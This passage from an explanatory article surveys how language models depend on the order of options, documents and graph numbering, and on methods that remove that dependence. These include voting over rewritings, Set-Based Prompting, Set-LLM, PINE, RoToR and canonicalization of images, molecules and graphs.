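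They then compared two ways of using 16 runs, where each run is a complete chain of reasoning with a final answer. One method runs the original prompt 16 times, the other runs 16 random rewritings once each, and both take the majority answer. For graph questions, a rewriting renumbers the nodes and reorders the list of edges. For the deduction task, which asks who is the tallest of 11 people, it reorders ten comparisons and rephrases some of them, so there are about 3.7 billion possible versions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

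| Task | Model | One run | Same prompt, 16 runs | 16 rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count edges, 24 nodes | Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 81 | 92 |
| Count edges, 16 nodes | Phi-4-mini | 71 | 89 | 99 |
| Count edges, 16 nodes | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 60 | 70 |
| Count a node's neighbors, 16 nodes | Qwen2.5-14B | 83 | 85 | 94 |
| Count a node's neighbors, 24 nodes | Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 40 | 38 |
| Find a cycle, 8 nodes | Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 69 | 65 |
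| Tallest of 11 people | Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 79 | 99 |

On the first task, the model solved only 6% of the graphs under all 16 numberings, and a random numbering gave the right answer 38% of the time. It could solve most of the graphs, but only under a minority of their numberings, and voting across numberings recovered the right answer for nearly all of them. In a longer comparison on the same task, accuracy levelled off at 89% with 64 runs on the original prompt and reached 99.5% with 64 rewritings. With 16 runs, the accuracies in that comparison were 83% and 100%, a larger gap than in the table, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

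Rewriting often made no difference. Across 98 combinations of model, graph task and graph size, it was significantly better in 24 and significantly worse in 3. On the deduction task, it was significantly better in 13 of 27 combinations and never significantly worse. It helps when the model's answer depends on the version and most versions lead to the right answer. On many 24-node graphs, most versions led Qwen2.5-7B to miscount a node's neighbors, so the vote returned a wrong count. The three losses were all in detecting cycles in 8-node graphs, where the models tended to report cycles that weren't there. A majority vote strengthens this kind of bias, whether over rewritings or repeated runs.

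One experiment used 500 four-option science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer under at least one reordering of the options on 25.6% of the questions. Voting over 16 random orderings gave 94.6% accuracy, 2.6 percentage points more than the same number of votes on the original order. Voting over four orderings gave 93.4%, and voting over all 24, with three answers each, gave 94.8%. The program has to translate each letter back to the option it stood for before counting votes. Without this step, accuracy fell to 24.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

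The last test used a small transformer that the researchers trained from scratch to count edges. When they trained it on one standard way of writing graphs, it had perfect accuracy on that format and 85% on random rewritings, which averaging over 16 rewritings raised to 99.5%. When they rewrote the training examples at random, it gave the same answer on every rewriting they tried, so averaging added nothing on this simple task. This does not prove that the network is invariant on every input. The four language models are all small and date from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models may depend less on how a graph is numbered, in which case averaging would help them less.

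## How can a language model be made independent of the order of options or documents?

Models larger and newer than those in the rewriting tests also depend on order. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (May 2026), Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli audited 18 models that accept text and images, including Gemini-Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5. They ran each question six times with the same material in different orders, and counted a flip if any two answers differed. On average across the models, reordering the answer options produced a flip on 36% of questions, reordering short passages of evidence on 41%, and reordering retrieved documents on 26%. Stronger models flipped less often. The most stable, Gemini-Pro 3.1, flipped on 11%, 13% and 8% respectively.

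Some of these flips come from randomness, since a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. When the team ran medical questions six times without changing the order of the evidence, Gemini-Pro changed its answer on 11% of them, compared with 20% when the order varied. So order explains a little under half of its flips on these questions. Six orderings are a small sample, though, and testing more could only reveal more flips.

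The audit also tried to fix the problem in two Gemini models with better prompts. Asking Gemini-Pro to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering reduced its flip rate on medical questions from 30% to 18%. The same prompt raised Gemini-Flash's rate from 26% to 30% and had no effect on math problems with pictures. No prompt can guarantee invariance, because the model's input still depends on the order.

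### Where order enters a transformer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace the dependence on order to position encoding and the causal mask. All other operations in a transformer process a token the same way regardless of its position.

Position encoding gives each token a number for its place in the text. With rotary encoding, the most popular kind, the network rotates each query and key vector by an angle that depends on this number, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Moving an option changes its distance from the question, and therefore the attention scores between their tokens.

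Language models learn to predict the next token, so a causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. If a prompt lists "red fox" and then "blue whale", the features of "blue whale" can depend on "red fox", but not the other way round.

Removing only the position encoding doesn't help, because a network can work out the order from the causal mask alone. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) tested this with Gemma 2B, a small open model, fine-tuned on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Without position encoding, its accuracy averaged 35.7% over all orderings of the options, and it answered only 14.8% of the questions correctly under every ordering.

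### Set-Based Prompting

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, change both parts of a trained model and leave its weights alone. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, has four steps:

1. The user marks where the unordered part of the prompt begins and ends, and where each segment (an option or a document) starts.
2. The program numbers the tokens of every segment from the same starting position.
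3. It blocks attention between tokens of different segments.
4. It continues the numbering after the longest segment, and the text that follows can attend to all segments.

The example prompt consists of the question "Which animal is heaviest", the options "red fox", "blue whale" and "ant", and then the word "Answer". In the table, each word is one token and positions start at 0. Every word can also attend to itself and to the earlier words in its own segment.

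| Part of the prompt | Ordinary positions | Can attend to | Set-Based positions | Can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is heaviest | 0–3 | – | 0–3 | – |
| red fox | 4–5 | question | 4–5 | question |
| blue whale | 6–7 | question, red fox | 4–5 | question |
| ant | 8 | question, red fox, blue whale | 4 | question |
| Answer | 9 | everything | 6 | everything |

Suppose the prompt lists the options as ant, blue whale, red fox. In the ordinary model, "fox" moves from position 5 to position 8 and can now attend to the other two options. With Set-Based Prompting, "red" and "fox" stay at positions 4 and 5 and attend to the same words as before. "Answer" stays at position 6 and attends to the same words at the same positions. Attention computes a weighted sum, so the order in which the program stores these words doesn't matter, and the model makes the same prediction for the next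 word.

### Set-LLM and the reason for blocking attention

Set-LLM (Egressy and Stühmer) makes similar changes and then fine-tunes the model to adapt to them. There are four changes: remove the position numbers, remove the causal mask from the prompt, number the words in each option from the same starting position, and block attention between options. After the first two changes, the model treats the whole prompt as an unordered collection of words. The last two restore the word order within the question and within each option.

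In the example, the options get the same positions as with Set-Based Prompting. "Answer" keeps its ordinary position 9, because Set-LLM counts the words in all the options when it resumes the numbering.

The masks of Set-LLM and Set-Based Prompting differ more. Set-LLM removes the causal mask from the prompt, so "red" can attend to "fox" and "Answer", and the question words can attend to every option. Only words from different options still can't attend to each other. Information about "blue whale" can reach "red fox" indirectly, because the question words can attend to "blue whale" in one layer and "red fox" can attend to the question words in the next. This can't happen in Set-Based Prompting, where the question words can't attend to anything after them.

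Once the causal mask is removed, shared positions alone make a model invariant to order, but they also leave it unable to distinguish some prompts with different meanings. Set-LLM therefore blocks attention between the elements of the set as well. Egressy and Stühmer illustrate the problem with a prompt containing the facts "Paris is great" and "London is awful". If both facts start at position 8, "Paris" and "London" are both at 8, and "great" and "awful" are both at 10. If every word can attend to every other, nothing connects "great" to "Paris" instead of "London". The facts "Paris is awful" and "London is great" put the same words at the same positions, so the model must respond identically to both prompts, although the preferred city differs. With attention blocked between the facts, "great" can attend to only one of the two city names, so the model can distinguish the prompts.

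Set-LLM's invariance theorem covers every reordering of whole options. Such a reordering doesn't change a token's position number, which depends only on its place within its option. It also doesn't change the mask value for two tokens, which depends only on whether they belong to the same option, to different options of one set, or to different parts of the prompt. The tokens, the attention scores and the mask are therefore all reordered in the same way, so the earlier argument that attention is equivariant applies to each layer. The last token of the prompt stays in place, so its features and the reply that the model generates from them don't change.

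### How much accuracy fine-tuning recovers

Set-Based Prompting has had mixed results without fine-tuning. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, and compared it with ordinary prompting under all 24 orderings of the options. For the Llama 2 models, Set-Based Prompting's accuracy was within or above the middle half of the 24 ordinary results. For Llama 3, its accuracy was about as low as that of ordinary prompting with the worst ordering.

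Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, found a much larger loss. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.3% to 31.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The two teams used different models and prompts, so the size of the loss probably depends on both.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons why performance can drop: the model does less computation, each option's features contain no information about the other options, and the model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, such as several words at one position. Fine-tuning can train the model on such inputs, but it can't restore the attention that the mask blocks.

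The table shows results for Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, in percent. Adversarial-order accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every tested ordering. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned every model in the table on the benchmark. "Extra pretraining" means they first trained the model on about 10,000 instruction-following examples.

| Model | Average over orderings | Adversarial order |
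|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.20 | 23.72 |
| Ordinary, majority vote over 24 orderings | 58.87 | 58.87 |
| Shared positions, attention not blocked | 51.28 | 51.28 |
| Set-LLM | 57.76 | 57.76 |
| Ordinary, extra pretraining | 56.32 | 26.88 |
| Ordinary, extra pretraining, majority vote | 60.15 | 60.15 |
| Set-LLM, extra pretraining | 65.02 | 65.02 |

The ordinary model's adversarial-order accuracy is lower than the 25% that guessing achieves on a single ordering. Majority voting runs the model on all 24 orderings and picks the option with the most votes, which removes the gap. If two options tie, the program picks one at random, so repeated queries can still give different answers.

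Set-LLM without extra pretraining is about one point less accurate than this vote, but takes one run instead of 24. With extra pretraining, it is about five points more accurate than the vote. (Another table in the paper gives 59.56 for the vote, which doesn't change the comparison.)

More than half of the 8.7-point difference between Set-LLM and the ordinary model comes from letting prompt words attend to later words, not from invariance. Egressy and Stühmer also trained a version that keeps ordinary positions and only removes the causal mask from the prompt. With extra pretraining, it averaged 61.26%, but its adversarial-order accuracy was only 34.47%.

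Across five base models and four benchmarks, a single run of Set-LLM beat the vote over orderings in 16 of 20 comparisons. Training took one to four hours on one GPU for each model and benchmark. All the tests used multiple-choice questions with two to five options, so they don't show how well fine-tuning works for long documents.

### Keeping attention between documents

Blocking attention lowers accuracy more as the number of documents grows. Yoon and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a question and 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They placed that document at several positions in the list. The table shows the range of accuracy over these positions, in percent.

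| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.2–54.7 | 51.0–54.8 | 51.5–55.6 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 42.5 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| PINE | 58.6–59.0 | 55.5–56.2 | 53.7–54.8 |
| RoToR | 61.4–61.6 | 59.6–61.4 | 59.0–59.5 |

PINE and RoToR, like Set-Based Prompting, need no training. But they let every segment attend to all the others, and prevent order dependence by assigning positions regardless of the segments' order in the prompt.

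PINE, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses attention scores to choose the positions. To compute the features of "red fox" in the earlier example, it treats "red fox" as the last option and calculates, without position encoding, how strongly "red fox" attends to each of the others. PINE puts more relevant options closer, so if the scores are 0.3 for "blue whale" and 0.1 for "ant", it numbers the words as if the prompt listed ant, blue whale, red fox. These scores don't depend on the original order, so the positions don't either. PINE repeats this for every option and every word after the options, in every layer and attention head. When Wang and colleagues tested it with 20 documents, it took about eight times as long as ordinary inference, though they had not optimized the code.

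The proof fails when two segments have equal scores, because the program may then use their order in the prompt to break the tie. Yoon and colleagues found that such ties are common in 16-bit arithmetic, where 30 documents had only 17.3 distinct scores on average.

RoToR sorts the segments once, for example alphabetically or by a relevance score from a separate model, and arranges them in a circle. Each segment then takes its turn at the end. In alphabetical order, the example gives these arrangements:

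- For the features of "ant": blue whale, red fox, ant.
- For the features of "blue whale": red fox, ant, blue whale.
- For the features of "red fox": ant, blue whale, red fox.

"Answer" always uses the alphabetical order. Ties occur only if two segments have identical text, and then swapping them changes nothing. For 30 documents, RoToR took 43% less time than PINE. Giving an ordinary model the sorted list would also remove the dependence on input order, as the next section discusses.

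RoToR's accuracy should be exactly the same wherever the relevant document is placed, but it varied by 1.8 points with 20 documents. Rounding errors are a possible cause, and a later section discusses the numerical precision that exact invariance needs.

Invariance also removes any benefit of a favorable order. Qwen1.5-7B, another open model, scored 72.5% when the relevant document came first among 20, and between 56.0% and 58.5% at the other positions tested. With RoToR, it scored about 63% at every position tested, which is above the ordinary model's average of about 60% but well below its best score.

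### Ranking many candidates in one run

A model that ranks items for a user should be equivariant, meaning that each item's score moves with it when the list changes order. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) builds this property into InvariRank, a system that reranks 25 films or books. Every candidate starts at the same position and can attend only to itself and the shared context of instructions and user history. A candidate's score is the average log-probability the model gives its tokens. One run scores all 25 candidates, and the program sorts them by score.

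With Llama-3B on film data, InvariRank's rankings changed less with input order than those of an ordinary model fine-tuned in the same way. Kendall's τ between rankings from different input orders, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.9883 for InvariRank and 0.8861 for the ordinary model.

Sharing positions without blocking attention gave only 0.54, while blocking attention without sharing positions gave 0.92. McIlroy-Young and colleagues likewise found that changing the attention mask reduced order dependence much more than changing the positions, although guaranteeing order independence requires both changes.

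InvariRank scored 2% to 10% below the ordinary model on nDCG@10, a measure that rewards placing relevant items near the top, across two base models and two datasets. Training compares pairs of candidates, but the trained model scores each candidate without information about the others, so it can't, for example, lower a book's score when the list also contains a newer edition.

### Judges that compare two replies

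Developers often use a language model as a judge that picks the better of two replies. Two replies have only two orders, so exact averaging takes two runs. Suppose the judge gives reply X a probability of 0.80 of being better when X comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. With a single run, X wins in one order and loses in the other. The average is 0.625 whichever order the user submits, so X wins. If a judge instead always gives the first reply 0.70, X gets 0.70 and 0.30, which average to 0.50. This tie is correct because the judge's preference depends only on position.

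If a judge returns only a verdict, the two runs in the first example give one vote to each reply, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule that doesn't depend on the order. Averaged verdicts can also be inconsistent across pairs, favoring X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

Wang and colleagues compared averaging with PINE on the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs in which one reply is known to be better. Llama-3-8B chose the better reply 80.3% of the time when it came first and 66.0% when it came second. Averaging over both orders gave 69.0%, and PINE gave 73.4%. PINE took about twice as long as one ordinary run on judging tasks, so it was no faster than averaging.

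PINE's reported gain is 8.1 points over random placement, which scored 65.3%. But random placement should score about 73%, the mean of the two fixed placements, so the gain may be overstated.

Isolating the replies works poorly for this task. Parallel Context Windows, an earlier method that also shares positions and blocks attention between segments, scored 56.5% on the same questions, where random guessing would score 50%.

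### Labels and meaningful order

Labelling the options with letters can make the output depend on their order again. Swapping the contents of "A. red fox" and "B. blue whale" gives two new segments, "A. blue whale" and "B. red fox", so the theorem doesn't apply. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that adding numbers to the options improved accuracy under all orderings but removed the guarantee. In the test by Yoon and colleagues, Set-Based Prompting scored 31.1% on MMLU in the original order and 33.0% in reverse, and labels may also explain this difference. Set-LLM avoids labels by having the model reply with the text of the option. A program can add letters for the user afterwards.

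Some inputs refer to an item's place in the list. "None of the above" makes sense only at the end, and a question may ask about "the second image". Paruchuri and colleagues had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions they had drawn from one image benchmark for this reason. Order can also be informative when the text doesn't mention it. Search engines usually list the most relevant documents first, and a model that ignores order can't use this.

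Yoon and colleagues try to handle such cases automatically with Selective Routing, which runs both the ordinary model and RoToR, adds 0.2 to the ordinary model's confidence, and returns the more confident answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, RoToR alone averaged 62.8% over reorderings of the options, compared with 65.5% for the ordinary model and 65.7% with routing. But routing no longer guarantees that the answer is independent of order. It scored 68.5% in the original order and 65.1% in reverse, almost the same gap as the ordinary model's 68.3% and 64.8%.

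A designer can keep the guarantee of order independence by writing relevant information, such as a document's date or search rank, into each segment. The information then moves with the segment, so the model can use it whatever order the segments come in.

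## How does canonicalization work, and how is it learned?

A program can make any language model independent of the order of answer options by sorting the options alphabetically before it writes the prompt. All 24 orderings of four options then produce the same prompt, so the model treats them identically, and this takes one run instead of one for each ordering. This is an example of canonicalization, which maps all equivalent inputs to one representative before the model processes them.

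Write x ~ y if x and y are equivalent for the task. A canonicalization is a function c that meets two conditions:

1. If x ~ y, then c(x) = c(y).
2. c(x) ~ x for every x.

Applying any model f after c gives an invariant function. If x ~ y, then c(x) = c(y) by the first condition, so f(c(x)) = f(c(y)).

The proof doesn't use the second condition either. A function that replaces every input with a blank page meets the first condition, and the resulting model is invariant but useless. The second condition ensures that the model still receives a version of the original input. It also ensures that canonicalization doesn't rule out any invariant function. If F is invariant, then F(c(x)) = F(x), so choosing f = F gives F back. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) proves a converse for group actions: a method of this kind can represent every invariant function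 only if it corresponds to choosing members of the orbit.

The proof needs an equivalence relation but no group. For example, the fractions 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 are equivalent, and reducing a fraction to lowest terms is a canonicalization. Doubling the numerator and denominator gives an equivalent fraction, but halving them to undo this doesn't always give whole numbers, as with 1/3. These doublings therefore don't form a group, but the guarantee is still exact. Canonical forms for text and code, covered in a later section, also rely on the proof not needing a group.

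Here are three cases where the equivalence does come from a group.

| Input | Change that should not matter | Representative | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of points | Shifting all points together | Subtract the mean | (1,2), (3,6) → (−1,−2), (1,2) |
| List of numbers | Reordering | Sort | (5,1,2) → (1,2,5) |
| Single number | Flipping the sign | Absolute value | −3 → 3 |

### Keeping the transformation for equivariant outputs

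Suppose the points in the table are moving particles, and a model has to predict their next positions. If we shift the particles, the prediction should shift by the same amount, but centering removes their original location. The program therefore has to store the mean, (2,4), and add it to the predicted positions.

In general, let h(x) be the group element that turns the representative into x, so that the representative is h(x)⁻¹x. The canonicalized model is

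φ(x) = h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹x).

It undoes the transformation, applies f, and then applies the transformation to the output. The model is equivariant if h is, meaning that h(gx) = g h(x):

φ(gx) = g h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx) = g h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹x) = g φ(x).

For an invariant output, the program leaves out the outer h(x).

### A small network chooses the rotation

It's easy to choose a standard position for a set of points, but much harder to write a rule that finds the upright orientation of a photograph. *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions* (Kaba, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) uses a small equivariant network to choose the transformation and a larger, unconstrained network to do the task.

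For example, the 2 × 2 image from the section on equivariant layers has rows (5, 1) and (2, 0), and the four rotated copies of the filter gave the responses (4, 1, −2, −3). We can read these as scores for "no turn", "one clockwise quarter turn", "two turns" and "three turns". "No turn" has the highest score, so f receives the image unchanged.

After a clockwise quarter turn, the rows are (2, 5) and (0, 1), and the scores are (−3, 4, 1, −2). Now "one turn" has the highest score, so the program turns the image back by 90 degrees, and f again receives the rows (5, 1) and (2, 0). Suppose f marks the top-right pixel, whose value is 1. For the turned image, the program rotates this mark clockwise to the bottom right, where the 1 now is.

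Kaba and colleagues tested their method on randomly rotated handwritten digits, the task Cohen and Welling had used to test group convolution. Their canonicalizer has only three layers.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 4.90% |
| Same network, trained on rotated copies | 3.30% |
| Canonicalizer with random, untrained weights, 4 rotations | 3.91% |
| Fixed rule based on the main axis of the digit | 3.35% |
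| Learned canonicalizer, 4 rotations | 2.41% |
| Learned canonicalizer, 64 rotations | 1.99% |
| Group convolution throughout, 4 rotations | 2.28% |

Group convolution is slightly better with four rotations, but with 64 the learned canonicalizer is better than a group-convolution network with the same number of parameters, which had an error of 2.28%. With canonicalization, the running time also hardly grows with the number of rotations, because only the small network has to handle them. On classifying 3D shapes, adding a canonicalizer to PointNet increased the time to process the test set from 18 to 20 seconds, while rebuilding PointNet from equivariant layers increased it to 30 seconds.

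### Choosing the transformation with an energy function

The canonicalizer doesn't have to be an equivariant network. Kaba and colleagues also define it through an energy function E, which assigns a number to each input:

h(x) = the g that minimizes E(g⁻¹x).

For quarter turns, the program computes the energy of all four rotated copies of the image and keeps the copy with the lowest. Every rotated version of the image has the same four copies, so the program keeps the same one each time. This works for any E, including an ordinary neural network, as long as it has a unique minimum.

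*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) runs a small unconstrained network on every transformed copy of the input and scores each copy by comparing the network's output with a reference vector. This takes one run of the small network per group element, but only one run of the large model.

For continuous rotations, the program can't try every angle. Kaba and colleagues used gradient descent, which sometimes got stuck in flat regions of the energy, and their error on the digits was 3.35%. An incomplete search weakens the guarantee of invariance, since two rotated copies of the same image can end up at different minima.

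The argument also requires every version of an input to have the same candidates. If a program searches only turns of up to 45 degrees, an image and its copy turned by 90 degrees have different candidates and may get different representatives. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) allows transformations that don't form a group, which makes the approach more widely applicable, but the argument no longer proves invariance for them.

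### Why a pretrained model may fail on the chosen pose

A canonicalizer may rotate every photograph to the same upside-down orientation. The combined model is then invariant, but a large model trained on upright photographs will do badly on them.

Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, studied this problem with ResNet50, an image classifier, fine-tuned on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was 97.0% on the original test images and 57.8% averaged over eight rotations of each. A learned canonicalizer nearly closed this gap, with 93.3% on the original images and 93.0% averaged over the rotations, but it lowered accuracy on the original images by almost four points.

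They found two causes. The canonicalizer started with random weights, so early in training it rotated images by arbitrary angles, and the classifier had to learn from unnatural images. The classification loss also gave the canonicalizer too little information about the right pose. Even after training, the orientations it chose for the test images were spread evenly over all angles.

Their solution is a prior, which is an extra training loss that pulls the chosen poses towards those in the training data. The canonicalizer gives each rotation a probability, and since most photographs in the dataset are already upright, the right choice for them is usually "no turn". The total loss is

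L = L_task + β · L_prior, where L_prior is the average of −log P(no turn | x) over the dataset.

The penalty is 0.36 if the canonicalizer gives "no turn" a probability of 0.7, and 3.0 if the probability is 0.05. The team set β to 100. The training data need no rotated copies, because the canonicalizer is equivariant. If it chooses "no turn" for an upright photograph, it must choose "quarter turn" for the same photograph turned by 90 degrees.

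With the prior, accuracy on CIFAR10 was 96.2% on the original images and 95.3% over the eight rotations. Fine-tuning on copies rotated by the same eight angles gave 95.8% and 94.4%, and it does not guarantee invariance.

The prior can also be used to train a canonicalizer for a model that stays frozen. Mondal and colleagues did this for two models that outline objects in photographs, Mask R-CNN and the much larger Segment Anything Model (SAM). The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the outlines match the correct ones.

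| Model | Original images | Average over four rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 45.57 | 27.67 |
| With a canonicalizer of 0.2 million parameters | 35.77 | 35.77 |
| With a canonicalizer of 1.9 million parameters | 44.51 | 44.50 |
| SAM | 62.34 | 58.78 |
| With a canonicalizer of 0.2 million parameters | 59.28 | 59.28 |
| With a canonicalizer of 1.9 million parameters | 62.13 | 62.13 |

The larger canonicalizer added 0.3% to SAM's parameters and 7.3% to its running time. SAM gained only about three points because it was already fairly robust to rotation. *CP²* (Van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers, 2025) reports a larger gain for Mask R-CNN, whose score on rotated images rose from 12.79 to 43.47 with a canonicalizer. Its score on unrotated images fell from 47.81 to 43.47.

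### Symmetric inputs and relaxed equivariance

Some inputs have no unique transformation. Suppose the 2 × 2 image has the rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). A half turn s leaves it unchanged, so an equivariant canonicalizer would have to satisfy

h(x) = h(sx) = s h(x),

which is impossible, because s is not the identity. In practice, the scores are tied. The filter from the earlier example gives (5, −5, 5, −5), so "no turn" and "two turns" are equally good.

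This tie doesn't affect an invariant output, since both choices give f the same image, but it can change an equivariant one. If f marks the top-right pixel, the program leaves the mark there after choosing "no turn" and moves it to the bottom left after choosing "two turns".

Kaba and colleagues therefore require only relaxed equivariance: for every g and x, there must be some s in the stabilizer of x such that h(gx) = g s h(x). The canonicalized model then has the same property, because

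φ(gx) = g s h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹s⁻¹x) = g s h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹x) = g s φ(x).

The middle step holds because s⁻¹ leaves x unchanged. The output is therefore equivariant up to a symmetry of the input. If the input has no symmetry, s is the identity, and this is ordinary equivariance.

Kaba and colleagues consider this an advantage, because relaxed equivariance allows a model to break symmetries. In the earlier example, an equivariant policy had to treat two identical drones alike. A canonicalizer that sorts the drones has to put one first, so f can output "move" for the first and "stay" for the second. But which drone comes first may depend on the order in which the program received them.

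Ties that don't come from a symmetry are more serious. Suppose the energy is lowest when the top-left pixel is brightest, and the image has rows (5, 5) and (2, 0). Two of its rotated copies have a 5 at the top left: the image itself, and the copy with rows (5, 0) and (5, 2). If the program tries the turns in a fixed order and keeps the first minimum it finds, some of the four rotated versions lead to one of these copies and others lead to the other, so the model is not invariant. To fix this, the program can compare the tied copies pixel by pixel and choose the one that comes first in numerical order, so that only identical copies can tie.

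### Which parts does the guarantee depend on?

The guarantee of invariance depends on having an exactly equivariant canonicalizer, or a complete search with a sound rule for ties, but not on the canonicalizer's weights. In the digit experiment, the canonicalizer with random weights was as equivariant as the trained one, although its error was higher. The small canonicalizer for Mask R-CNN gave identical scores on original and rotated images, but lowered accuracy by almost ten points. The pose prior, the task model and its training data also affect only accuracy.

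The designer must also specify the right group in advance. According to van der Linden and colleagues, specifying too many rotations, such as eight when the data contain only four, makes little difference. The network is not guaranteed to be invariant to transformations outside the group.

Finally, the program must be able to undo the transformation exactly. Quarter turns only move pixels, but a 45-degree turn requires interpolating between them. Mondal and colleagues give this interpolation as one reason for the remaining difference between 96.2% and 95.3% on CIFAR10.

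The canonicalizer can also jump from one pose to another after a tiny change in the input, as Kaba and colleagues acknowledge. This is often unavoidable, for reasons the next section explains.

### Canonicalizing without any training

In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train no canonicalizer. They use an out-of-distribution score as the energy. This score measures how much an input differs from the training data. They compared about twenty such scores and nine search methods.

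In one test, ResNet-50 correctly classified 48.0% of photographs of objects that had been rotated and pasted onto new backgrounds. Trying 17 rotations of each image and keeping the one whose features were closest to those of stored training images raised this to 60.7%. Averaging the predictions over 16 rotations gave 54.9%. The choice of score mattered, since choosing the rotation by an energy based only on the classifier's outputs gave 48.3%.

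This method doesn't guarantee invariance, because the score can have several minima in one orbit and the search is incomplete for larger groups of transformations. The method also often transforms images that didn't need it, and accuracy on these fell well below that of the plain classifier. Lindner and colleagues therefore add a gate that transforms an image only if its score exceeds a threshold. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but an upright image may now pass through unchanged while its rotated copy ends up in a slightly different pose.

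### Objects that change size independently

A dog in a photograph can be nearer or farther away, and so look larger or smaller, while the background stays the same. Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* that such changes don't form a group, because enlarging the dog may cover another object, and shrinking it again doesn't bring that object back.

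One canonicalization approach approximates changes to an image with smooth stretching. In one dimension, a continuous, strictly increasing function moves points without changing their order. Such functions form a group, since we can compose and invert them. A small network repeatedly adjusts the stretching until it stops changing, and the method applies this step to the features between layers instead of to the image.

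On ImageNet photographs in which one object had been resized by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, the image classifier Swin reached 77.94% accuracy without the method and 78.32% with it. Canonicalizing the image itself, by choosing among 64 ways of stretching it, reduced accuracy to 74.67%. The method lowered a measure of how much the outputs changed with object size only from 8.93 to 8.82, so the model was still far from invariant. The method helped more on images of three handwritten digits of different sizes, where this measure fell from 5.44 to 2.08 and accuracy rose from 94.3% to 96.9%.

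### Generating molecules in a standard pose

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. For molecules, it should be equally likely to produce every rotation of a molecule and every numbering of its atoms. Most designers achieve this with equivariant layers.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Diffusion Models with Symmetries through Canonicalization*, put every training molecule into a standard pose and atom order, then train an unconstrained model on the results. They apply a random rotation and a random renumbering of the atoms to each generated molecule, which makes the final distribution exactly invariant however well the model has learned.

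This also makes training easier. If the data contain a molecule in many orientations, a very noisy version could have come from any of them, so the prediction with the smallest average error is a blend of them all. Zhou and colleagues prove that canonicalization removes the error caused by this ambiguity, under an assumption about how training pairs noise with data. They report clearly better results than equivariant models on QM9 and GEOM-DRUG, two standard collections of molecules, with similar or less computation. Their best model also has a new architecture, which may account for part of its lead.

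The Fiedler vector determines the order of the atoms. It assigns each atom a number based on the bonds and tends to place strongly connected atoms close together. It takes little computation, but it can give two atoms the same number, and reversing all its signs gives an equally valid vector.

### Canonical labelling of graphs

A canonical labelling numbers the nodes of any graph so that two graphs that differ only in their original numbering become identical.

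The simplest method tries every numbering of the nodes, writes a code for each, and keeps a numbering with the smallest code. For three nodes in a chain, the code can be three digits, each 1 or 0, that show whether nodes 1 and 2, nodes 1 and 3, and nodes 2 and 3 are connected. If the middle node has number 1, the code is 110. If it has number 2, the code is 101, and if it has number 3, the code is 011. The smallest code is 011, so the middle node gets number 3. The two end nodes can take the other numbers in either order, because swapping them is a symmetry of the chain.

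This method takes n! steps, which is too many even for 20 nodes. Practical programs such as nauty first sort the nodes by properties that don't depend on the numbering, such as how many neighbors they have, and then by the properties of those neighbors. They try several numberings only for nodes that are still tied. Most graphs take a fraction of a second, but some highly regular graphs, in which all nodes look alike, can take exponentially long. No known algorithm runs in polynomial time on all graphs. Such an algorithm could also test whether any two graphs are the same up to numbering, by comparing their canonical forms, and no polynomial-time method is known for that either. Polynomial-time algorithms do exist for graphs in which every node has a limited number of neighbors, as in molecules.

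A canonical labelling would make a language model's answers to graph questions exactly independent of how the nodes are numbered, with only one run of the model. The answers wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. In the edge-counting test by Tahmasebi and Weber, a vote over 16 numberings was right far more often than one run. A canonical numbering produces only one answer, so its accuracy would probably be close to that of one run, unless the model happens to do better with that numbering.

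## Why is continuous canonicalization often impossible, and what follows?

Suppose a program puts two points in the plane into a standard order by sorting them by their first coordinate, then passes them to a network. The points (0, 1) and (0.001, 0) are already in order, so the network receives 0, 1, 0.001, 0. If the second point moves to (−0.001, 0), it comes first, and the network receives −0.001, 0, 0, 1. Moving one point by 0.002 has changed the network's input by about 1.4.

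Let f return the height (second coordinate) of the first point on its list. This f is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. The model that sorts the list and then applies f is exactly invariant to reordering, but its output jumps from 1 to 0, so it is not continuous.

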